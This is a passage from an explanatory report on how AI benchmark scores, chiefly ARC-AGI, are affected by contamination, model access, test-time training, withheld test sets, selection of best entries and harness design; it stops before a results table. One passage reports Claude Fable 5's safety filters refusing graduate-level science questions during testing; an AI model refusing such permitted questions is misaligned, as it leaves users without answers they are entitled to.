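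ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't tell whether companies did it on purpose. The colour code is weak evidence for such a large claim. It shows that Gemini had learned about ARC, but it could have done so from the public tasks or articles about them. It doesn't show that Google generated any synthetic tasks or that the model had seen any withheld questions. Chollet and colleagues also say they can't measure how much the effect helps.

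Training on synthetic puzzles that resemble a benchmark's tasks is not enough by itself for a high score. The NVARC team relied heavily on such puzzles in 2025, but its small model solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In the same year, a tiny system called CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with no training before the test, so some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles require no practice.

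"Overfitting" is a slightly odd word for what ARC Prize describes, because a model that has practised on a million puzzles and then solves new ones has generalised, at least within that type of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues accept that this reflects real progress in AI reasoning. The 98.5% that several models scored on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2026 is therefore good evidence that they can solve new puzzles of that type, but weaker evidence that they could learn a quite different kind from three examples.

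The ARC-AGI-3 organisers tried to make practice on one game less useful for the next. They compared the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate solutions. If each separate program has 1,000 lines and a joint program needs no more than 1,000, the games are probably too similar. *ARC-AGI-3* also recommends that withheld tasks differ in kind from the published ones.

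The published games are still subject to ordinary contamination. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, which were already online when OpenAI released the models. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but they warn that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds, so they treat their near-perfect scores as results for the public games only. Gemini's use of the colour code makes such recognition a realistic worry.

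## Fine-tuned open models and black-box API models

A team that has a model's weights can change the model and inspect it while it runs. Someone who uses a model through an API can do neither, and knows about its training only what the provider discloses. In return, the API user gets a far larger model than a contest team could run. For ARC-AGI-2, the two kinds of access differ as follows:

| | Open-weight model in the Kaggle contest | API model tested by ARC Prize |
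|---|---|---|
| Training on ARC-like tasks | The team decides | The provider decides |
| Updating weights during the test | Allowed | Not available to the tester |
| Questions | Fully private | Semi-private |
| Hardware | Four L4 chips for 12 hours | Whatever the provider uses |
| What the tester can see | Every token and its probability | What the provider returns |
| Repeating the test a year later | Possible with the same files | Possible only if the provider still offers the same model |

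The limit in the hardware row is severe. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on the contest's four chips. It produced about 490 tokens per second. That is 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or about 88,000 for each of the contest's 240 tasks. The o3 preview used almost four times as many per task in its smaller run.

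Access to the weights also lets a team repair a model. While reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B sometimes produced the token that ends its turn, so the tester got an empty answer. On ten tasks at low effort, this happened in 11 of 26 requests. Nguyen and Trinh could see the token's probability at each step and block the token. Blocking it raised accuracy on those tasks from 36.7% to 66.7%. With an API model, a tester would have seen only the empty answers and could not have known whether the model or the server was at fault.

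### One model tested both ways

Qwen3.8-27B is a useful case because ARC Prize also tested it, without the 12-hour limit. Both tests used the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

| Test of Qwen3.8-27B | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize, reasoning turned off | 1.5% |
| ARC Prize, low effort | 22.8% |
| ARC Prize, highest effort | 42.4% |
| Offline in 12 hours, low effort | 9.9% |
| Offline in 12 hours, highest effort | 26.8% |
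| Offline in 12 hours, after fine-tuning and with better use of the time | 44.0% |

At the highest effort, the model scored 26.8% under the contest's conditions, about 16 points below its 42.4% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. A likely reason is that the offline system had to cut off its reasoning at 64,000 tokens. In a similar run on public tasks, about half of all attempts reached that limit, and only 8% of those were right. A reader who didn't know that both scores came from the same model would probably conclude that the one on the leaderboard was better.

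Nguyen and Trinh then recovered the whole loss. They fine-tuned the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, gave every question one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program that the system could check against the worked examples. They attribute most of the gain to how the system used its time, not to the fine-tuning. Their version finally scored 44.0% and the original 42.4%, but a difference of 1.6 points on 120 tasks is well within chance and is not evidence that theirs is better.

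### Test-time training, step by step

Open weights also allow test-time training, in which the system trains the model on each puzzle's own examples before answering it. Nguyen and Trinh credit Akyürek and colleagues with showing that this improves accuracy on ARC. Their paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, took second place in ARC Prize's 2024 paper awards. The four-cell puzzle from the start, in which one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, shows how the method works:

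1. **Leave one example out.** The puzzle has three worked examples. The system treats one as a question and keeps the other two as its examples. Doing this for each example in turn gives three practice tasks with known answers.
2. **Make more versions.** Rotating and mirroring all the grids of a practice task together gives eight versions. With 16 different colour schemes as well, the three practice tasks become 3 × 8 × 16 = 384.
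3. **Train an adapter.** The system leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million numbers, while an adapter made of two thin tables, 4,000 by 256 and 256 by 4,000, has about 2 million.
4. **Predict.** The model answers the real test question in several rotated and recoloured versions, and the system converts each answer back to the original position and colours.
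5. **Vote.** The system submits the two answers with the most support, discards the adapter and starts afresh on the next puzzle.

Besides adding data, the second step rules out "fill the grid with the colour on the left", the wrong rule that fits all three original examples, because the coloured cell is on the right in the mirrored versions. The method's designers thus supplied the knowledge that a rotated or recoloured ARC puzzle is still a sensible ARC puzzle.

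NVARC, the 2025 winner, used a variant of this. Its system makes 128 altered copies of each task, with the examples in shuffled order, and trains the adapter on them once. It then shows the model 16 versions of the test question and searches for answers one token at a time, dropping any partial grid whose probability falls to 0.2 or below. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most four complete answers per version can survive. Each surviving answer gets the score

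number of times found − average of −ln(probability)

where the average is over eight new versions of the question. An answer found 12 times with an average of 0.7 scores 11.3, and one found three times with an average of 0.1 scores 2.9. The first term usually decides, so this is mostly a vote.

The whole process must fit within the contest's limit of 12 hours on four chips, which provides 172,800 seconds of chip time, or 720 seconds for each of 240 tasks. According to Nguyen and Trinh, NVARC's system takes 517 to 1,371 seconds per task, including 193 to 870 seconds for training.

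They also measured how much the result depends on these steps. The released NVARC model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks over four runs. Without test-time training or the search, and with another model choosing among its samples, it scored 10.42%. Because that run removed both test-time training and the search, the 18.5-point drop can't be attributed to test-time training alone. In a small test without the search, training on each task raised the number of public questions solved from two to three out of 18. With a learning rate one fifth as large, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights, the system scored 25.69%. With longer training and a slightly looser search, it scored 20.00%, perhaps because the extra training used up time that other tasks needed. These were single runs, and repeated runs with identical settings typically varied by about two points.

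An API user can't do test-time training unless the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, and even then would have to fine-tune the model separately for every puzzle. So a comparison between a system that uses test-time training and an API model partly reflects what each kind of access permits.

### The competition winners, 2024 to 2026

| Year | Benchmark | Winner | Model | Compute budget | Private score |
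|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 8 billion weights | About $10 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 4 billion weights | About $50 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | Open source | Same chips and time as 2025 | 91.25% |

In 2024 the ARChitects combined test-time training with the kind of search NVARC later adopted. They chose among candidate answers by the probability the model assigned to each across several rotated versions. In 2025 they switched to a model that fills in and revises the whole grid instead of writing it cell by cell, and came second with 16.53%. MindsAI, which had scored 55.5% the year before, came third with 12.64%. The 2025 scores were lower because the contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2, not because either team had become worse.

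NVARC trained its model on a large collection of mostly synthetic puzzles before the contest and added test-time training. NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the team, announced 24.03% as a score on the "public leaderboard", but ARC Prize (2025) lists it as the private score. ARC Prize's label is almost certainly right. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the leaderboard Kaggle shows during the contest uses the semi-private tasks, and Nguyen and Trinh give 27.64% as the result NVARC itself reported on hidden tasks.

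Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the private tasks, but doesn't describe Chen's model or method. Readers can check the details because ARC Prize's 2026 rules require teams to publish their solutions before they receive an official private score. A team that kept its method secret, as MindsAI did in 2024, would not receive one.

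The rise from 24.03% to 91.25% is easier to interpret than most comparisons in this field, because both winners ran offline on the same hardware and were tested on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It shows how much more a team could do with $50 of computing after a year, but not how much of the gain came from better methods, because teams in 2026 could also start from better open-weight models.

Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that the starting model mattered a great deal. They worked with three models under the same limits:

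| Starting model | Semi-private score offline |
|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-weight model | 33.1% (mean of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.7% |

The third model has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token. The team deleted about 40% of the model's specialised sub-networks to free chip memory for more reasoning at once, which would be impossible with a model behind an API. The team adapted its procedure to each model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model. More training on ARC tasks had a much smaller effect. Training the NVARC model on 1,920 real task records added about three points, and none of the models also trained on synthetic puzzles beat the one trained only on real tasks.

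By the end of 2026, the best offline solver scored almost as high as the best API models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the semi-private tasks, 4.6 points above Fields Model's private score. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so even if the two task sets are equally hard, the gap could be due to chance.

### Tiny models trained from scratch

Some ARC systems contain no language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first place in the 2025 paper prize, has 7 million weights; NVARC's model has more than 500 times as many. It starts with a guess at the answer grid and improves it in up to 16 steps, carrying a separate internal state from one step to the next. ARC Prize reports scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for the Tiny Recursive Model. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and trains a new network for each puzzle, searching for the shortest description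 that reproduces the examples.

A model with few weights can still need a lot of computing. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) estimates that training the Tiny Recursive Model for ARC-AGI-1 takes 33 hours on a machine with H100 chips. CompressARC needs about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, so the contest's 240 tasks would take 20 hours on four cards, well over the limit. Vakde's model needed much less computing, reaching 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after an hour and a half of training. It learns all the puzzles together, using a separate set of learned numbers to identify each one. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

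These systems also improved quickly. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard.

Case and Danger (2026) used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. They call this "on par" with the top three private scores of 2025, but it is close only to the third, MindsAI's 12.64%, which was measured on different tasks.

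They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's solver and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they take to show that the combination beats either part alone. The leaderboard uses semi-private tasks, on which the released NVARC model alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. The gain over NVARC is therefore about 2.6 points, which is not much larger than the usual variation between runs. Comparing against NVARC's 24.03% would overstate the gain as 7.5 points, because that score comes from the private tasks. The combination may well be better, but one run is weak evidence for it.

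### When the name stays and the model changes

An API model can change while its name stays nearly the same, whereas downloaded weights stay fixed until someone edits them. For example, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, while the earlier preview had scored 76% and 88%. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had changed the model itself, stopped training it directly on ARC tasks, added image input, reduced test-time compute and tuned the model for chat and other products.

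Treating the scores as measurements of two models avoids the conclusion that o3 got much worse in four months, but it doesn't show which of the five changes caused the drop. A change of weights isn't needed to explain such a large drop, since the same Qwen3.8-27B weights scored anywhere from 1.5% to 42.4% on the same tasks, depending on how long the model reasoned. That was on a different benchmark, so it doesn't establish what happened to o3, but it makes the reduced compute a plausible main cause.

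ARC Prize couldn't look inside the released model to find out. It noted that o3 at medium effort scored far above 30%, roughly the most that models writing a single chain of reasoning usually reached, and speculated that OpenAI might be using better sampling or some other extra processing. It also timed the answers and found that two smaller OpenAI models produced tokens faster at low effort than at medium or high. This hints that the effort setting changes something besides the length of the reasoning, but ARC Prize could not determine what.

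One name can also cover several models at the same time. ARC Prize's results page lists "GPT-5.6 (Sol · Terra · Luna)" at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A version of GPT-5.6 Luna from three weeks later has its own row, with 59.6%. The first row presumably gives the best score among the three models, so "GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%" would mislead a customer buying Luna.

Open-weight models also come in versions, but testers can keep the files and record exactly which ones they used. DeepSeek puts the date in some of its model names, which helps identify the version. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% in September 2026 and V4.1 Flash 1017 at 78.1% in October. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of this difference is about 4 points, so a 5.2-point gain isn't enough to establish that the update was an improvement.

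### What a specialised solver's score is evidence of

People often object that a specialised solver's contest score has no bearing on general ability. This is a valid reason not to rank these solvers against general models. NVARC's model has a vocabulary of 16 tokens, mostly colours and markers, so it can't write a sentence. Vakde's model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and GPT-4o scored 9% with a plain prompt, but GPT-4o could also write a letter or fix a computer program.

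Skill at one type of puzzle may not carry over to a similar type. Nguyen and Trinh trained a version of the NVARC model on 36,000 synthetic puzzles. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on a sample of real ARC-AGI-2 tasks, its correct answers went from nine to eight out of 47.

A specialised solver's score is good evidence about what a benchmark requires. If a system with no language and no general knowledge can solve a task, the task doesn't require them, and a general model's success on it is little evidence that the model used them. ARC-AGI-1 had this weakness from early on. According to ARC Prize, the teams in the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private tasks, and all of them relied on some form of brute-force search. A general model that scored 45% on that set might therefore have solved only tasks that at least one of those searches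 could also solve.

A specialised solver's success on a task shows that the task doesn't require general ability, but a general model may still solve it by reasoning, just as a person can work out a sum that a calculator does mechanically. Comparing general models only on the tasks that all the specialised solvers miss would give stronger evidence about reasoning than comparing their total scores.

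Offline systems can also use general models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is a general reasoning model that fits on four chips. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, had used a similar general model in its entry halfway through the year. According to ARC Prize, the team found that better starting models improved the results and hand-made tools made them worse. The 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore shows that the benchmark no longer requires a data centre, but whether it still requires a general model depends on how Chen's solver works.

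## Public, semi-private and fully private test sets

If test questions never leave the organiser's control, a model can't have memorised the answers, and a developer can't keep adjusting a system until it solves those particular questions. But the withheld set may still be harder or easier than the published one. Developers who are allowed to submit many times can also learn from their scores without seeing any of the questions.

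Systems tested on hidden questions also often run under tighter limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists an official score of 16.53% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, obtained within the Kaggle limits, next to results for commercial models that ran without those limits on the public games. The scores are also calculated differently, since only the hidden score gives later levels more weight.

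### Who sees the questions

| ARC set | Who can read the questions | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | None |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and providers' servers during a test | Agreements to keep no data |
| Fully private | A few trusted parties | Entries run offline |

ARC Prize requires zero data retention from providers, so they must agree not to keep the questions sent to their servers. It leaves web search off, because a search could put a question on the web, and it reads the code of outside submissions to check that they don't log sensitive information. It also limits how many systems it tests, partly because every test exposes the questions again. Some questions may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

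Several AI companies fund the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests their models. It announced five of them as sponsors when it started its programme of verified scores. Under its policy, sponsors get no privileged access to the withheld sets.

The protection can change a score. In Land's official run, the API mode with zero data retention disabled tool calls. The protection also limits research on ARC-AGI-3. *Schema* (2026), which tests a program built around commercial models, covers only the 25 public games because ARC Prize does not release the other 110 for general academic use.

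Withholding questions also doesn't stop a company from practising on the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The model scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, nearly four times the previous listed record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less, and did worse on one game with an unusual combination of rules. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated case and that the results didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Ning later agreed there was a broader gain, though a far smaller one than on ARC-AGI-3.

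### The 2024 calibration

When ARC Prize created the semi-private set in 2024, it meant all the evaluation sets to be equally hard, and ran several systems on two of them to check. ARC Prize published these results:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 contest | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
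| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The standard errors assume that each public score covers all 400 tasks. Only icecuber's gap is clearly too large to be luck.

ARC Prize suggested four possible causes for the gaps: small samples, contamination, overfitting to the public tasks, and a difference in difficulty, since it had created the public set first. One system's two scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart. If only icecuber had been tested, its fall from 39% to 17% could be explained either by its designer having fitted the program to the public tasks or by the semi-private tasks being much harder.

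Greenblatt's program makes the second explanation less likely. It had almost the same public score as icecuber, but its score did not drop on the semi-private tasks. If those tasks were harder for every system, both scores should have dropped by about the same amount. The two systems' gaps between public and semi-private scores differ by 23 points, more than three times the standard error of that difference, so something specific to icecuber must account for much of its drop.

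Overfitting is the obvious explanation for why icecuber, a brute-force search program, lost half its score on the semi-private tasks. But those tasks may also happen to include fewer that a short combination of grid operations can solve. ARC Prize could test this with a second search program whose designer had never looked at the public evaluation tasks. If that program also lost half its score, the semi-private tasks are harder for search programs in general. If it lost little, icecuber was probably overfitted.

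The three language models all lost some points, which either a slightly harder set or shared contamination could explain. Many language models train on GitHub, which hosts solutions to the public tasks and programs from past contests. Comparing several systems can only separate a cause they share from one that affects a single system, so it cannot distinguish shared contamination from a harder set.

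Later results suggest that the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 is a few points harder than the public evaluation set. The o3 preview scored 7 points lower on it with six samples per task and 4 points lower with 1,024. Greenblatt's result is also compatible with this, because the gap between his scores on the two sets has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

Human results don't show whether the private or the public evaluation tasks are harder. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, and that 99% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of ten online workers. Nearly all the tasks are therefore solvable, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the private scores are for individuals, while the public figure counts a task as solved if any of the ten workers solved it.

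### How much disagreement ARC Prize accepts

ARC Prize now checks the gap before it accepts an outside submission. The public and semi-private scores must be in "good agreement", and the limit depends on the version:

| Version | Largest accepted gap | Set that ARC Prize expects to be easier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Neither, since the difficulty is closely matched |
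| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-private |

Of the five systems in the 2024 table, only icecuber would fail under these limits. Land's public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 were 3.2 points apart, slightly over the limit, but ARC Prize still verified the result, perhaps because it rounded the gap or applied a different rule at the time.

A limit in percentage points works poorly for very low or very high scores. GPT-4o could have memorised every public task it solved and still passed, because its public score was only 9%. Agreement between the public and semi-private scores also can't reveal a leak of both sets, because a model that had seen both sets of answers would score about the same on each.

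For that reason, ARC Prize also tracks how the gap changes over time. Suppose new models usually score 7 points lower on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public ones, and over a year the gap falls to 1 point. The tasks haven't changed, so the semi-private ones are no easier than before. One explanation is that the models have now been exposed to the semi-private tasks as well.

The gap between public and semi-private scores also shrinks as models get better at a benchmark, because both scores approach 100%. Several models now score 98.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so their public scores can be at most 1.5 points higher. A shrinking gap therefore stops being a useful warning sign on an old benchmark, where the questions have had the most exposure. It would be more convincing if it appeared in many models while both scores were still around 50%, since chance can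 easily move one model's gap by 5 points.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder

ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of which ARC-AGI-3 sets are harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, the March 2026 technical report, describes the private games, including the semi-private ones, as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the public games and deliberately different in kind. In its testing policy, ARC Prize calls the public games harder and expects systems to do better on the semi-private ones.

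The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with the technical report. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Sol's score as 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The 5.55-point gap is well within the 15-point limit, but its direction is the opposite of the one anticipated in the policy.

Results from one model on so few games aren't enough to settle the question. If each game were scored all or nothing, the standard error of the gap would be nearly 8 points. Partial scores make the standard error smaller, but the gap could still easily be due to chance. The public games had also been online for more than three months when Sol came out, so familiarity with them could have raised its public score even if they were harder.

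The two documents also come from different times. The policy mentions results for GPT-6 Astra, so ARC Prize must have revised it in September 2026 or later. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the technical report describes what the designers intended and the policy describes what ARC Prize has since seen in tests of stronger models, though the policy gives no figures. A set can also be harder for one generation of models and easier for the next if the two generations fail for different reasons. So there is no reliable way to convert a public ARC-AGI-3 score into a semi-private one.

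OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with different software around it. This score should be compared with Sol's 13.3% on the same games, which makes the gain almost threefold. Comparing it with the 7.8% on the leaderboard would give a fivefold gain, but part of that difference comes from the questions, not the software.

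### Claude Fable 5 and the missing score

A provider may refuse to delete what testers send it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that rule, but that ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions.

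The standoff has since ended, at least for the older versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated to the model's release, so it doesn't show when the tests took place. There is also no explanation of what changed. Anthropic's next major model, Opus 5, came out in July with no data retention, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5.2, from November, has scores on all three versions.

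The gap in the table also affected how people read other models' results, since leaving a model out can raise the others' ranks but never lower them. On July 24 ARC Prize named Opus 5 the highest-performing model on ARC-AGI-3, which could only mean the highest among models with a score. The Decoder, citing ARC Prize, put Fable-class models at around 20%, although ARC Prize's table has no such entry. If that figure is right, Opus 5 was still first, but its score was 1.5 times the next best model's, not almost 4 times. If Fable 5 would have scored 35%, Opus 5 was not first.

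When other organisations tested Fable 5 in June, some questions went unanswered. Anthropic's safety filters screened every request, and in its API they refused questions that seemed to concern subjects such as biology or cybersecurity. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a testing company, published scores using both methods. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

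The 55.56% figure is the relevant one for a chemist who wants to know how often the product answers correctly without help. Both figures have uses, but neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because one includes another model's answers and the other counts questions that never reached Fable 5.

### Picking the best of many entries

Even a perfectly secret test overstates the winner's ability if there are many entries, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose 27 entries are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 4.3 points, as the o3 preview's did on 100 tasks. The chance that all 27 stay below some level is the chance that one does, multiplied by itself 27 times. For this to be one half, each entry must have a 97.5% chance of staying below the level, which puts the level 1.95 standard errors above the true ability, or 8.4 points. The average for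 the best entry is slightly higher:

| Equally good, independent entries | Expected gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 6.6 points |
| 27 | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 10.8 points |

The gain keeps rising with more entries, but more and more slowly.

The table overstates the effect when all entries answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every score without giving any entry an advantage. Wang's rule of thumb implies that about half the variance is shared. The gain from picking the best entry is then multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it from 8.6 points to about 6.

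ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in that year's ARC contest, Chollet and colleagues counted 15,154 from 1,455 teams in 2025, and Faisal reports 98,208 from 8,466 teams across the two contests of 2026. Teams averaged about 10 to 12 entries each year. A team that submitted that many equally good versions and kept the best score could expect to gain about 5 points.

Choosing an entry on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this gain. The ARC-AGI-2 contest does this by ranking teams on the semi-private tasks while it runs and on the private tasks at the end. NVARC scored 27.64% on the semi-private tasks and 24.03% on the private ones. Luck in a single run is a poor explanation for this drop, even though its size is what one would expect from selection, because the released model averaged slightly above 27.64% in Nguyen and Trinh's repeated runs. The team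 may have tuned its system to the semi-private tasks without seeing them, by keeping the changes that raised its score. Alternatively, the private tasks may be slightly harder, or the drop may be due to chance.

On public questions, builders can even select results game by game. Zeng and colleagues reached 98.98% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by running Opus 4.8 first, rerunning every game that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and keeping the higher score for each game. They disclose this rule, but it inflates the result even if the second model is no better than the first. If a model had an equal chance of scoring 60 or 100 on each game, it would average 80. Rerunning the games that scored 60 would, on average, turn half of them into 100s and raise the overall average to 90. The procedure uses each game's score to decide whether to rerun it, so nobody could use it in a single run on withheld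 games.

### Private variants at LMArena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the rating they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4's release. In one of the paper's experiments, two identical copies of one model received ratings 17 points apart.

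LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It said there was no point in publishing ratings for models that were not publicly available. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated versions of a company's model as if their scores differed only by chance.

That objection is partly right, because a company that tests 27 versions and releases the one people like best may have found a better product. The part due to luck is also fairly small. Suppose each version got 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. The standard error of its win rate would be 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points, and the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 13 rating points by luck. This is enough to move a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking, but not to turn a mediocre model into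 a leader. LMArena could remove the gain by rating the released model only on votes cast after the company chose it.

Meta's second place in April 2025 involved more than luck, because the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The Llama 4 model that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and it changed the rules but kept private testing. In August 2025, for example, Google's image model appeared on the site as "nano-banana" before its release.

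ARC Prize's policy leaves room for something similar. ARC Prize may test a model before release, but must publish the result within 30 days of the release. Versions that are never released have no deadline, so a company could in principle have several versions tested and release only one. ARC Prize tells providers that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated feedback, which limits the problem if ARC Prize enforces this.

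### FrontierMath's hidden problems

Who can see the private questions also matters. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 and kept almost entirely unpublished. The next month, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no other model had passed 2%. Only then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, which many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known.

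Epoch apologised in January 2025 for not being more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April Epoch tested the released o3 itself, and the model scored about 10%. The released model was different from the one announced, OpenAI had probably used more compute, and Epoch had since changed the problem set. These differences could explain the lower score, which critics took as a sign that the first was inflated.

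A better test compares one model's results on the problems OpenAI holds with its results on those it doesn't. In January 2026, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 10 of the 20 for which it did not. Memorised solutions would have produced the opposite pattern. This result doesn't rule out memorisation in o3's 2024 score, which came from a different model and mostly different problems. Epoch can't repeat the 2024 test because OpenAI never released the o3 preview.

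## The software around the model

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions because testers used different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's own harness does little more than send a puzzle and receive a grid. But an ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness controls how much of what the model learned at move 5 is still available to it at move 200.

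A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Each request must therefore contain all the information about the game that the model needs, and it must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The harness builds a new request for every move. Its designer decides what to include, what to drop when the history gets too long, and whether the model may use tools such as a code interpreter.

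### What a model loses between moves

In July 2026 OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded all of a model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes. Suppose that at move 5 a model pushes a red block, sees a wall disappear on the other side of the grid, and concludes in its private reasoning that red blocks open walls. If that conclusion isn't in the notes, the model has to work it out again at move 6.

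The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 grids at most. Games often last much longer. Even an NVIDIA system that played more efficiently than most needed an average of 265 actions to finish a public game. By move 50, the grids that showed the wall disappearing would be gone too.

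ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex keep the private reasoning in the conversation, which OpenAI calls retained reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, they replace it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. With these settings, the conclusion about red blocks would still be there at move 6 and would probably be in the summary by move 50. A summary can omit something important, but truncation removes the oldest messages regardless of what they contain.

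OpenAI turned on both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol and ran it on the 25 public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The 25-point gain is probably not due to chance, since by Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points at most, even if each game counted as all or nothing.

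OpenAI says that compaction improved the score further once the reasoning was retained, but it gives figures only for the two settings together. Running each setting alone would have shown how much each contributed. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tests the parts of a different harness by comparing four agents, each with more parts than the last. The first works only with text, the second also writes a program that models the game, the third regularly simplifies the program, and the fourth has to make it reproduce every recorded observation exactly. The fourth agent's program also connects to the agent differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate every part.

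### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize made a larger comparison in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that it preserves this way. The results on the 55 semi-private games were:

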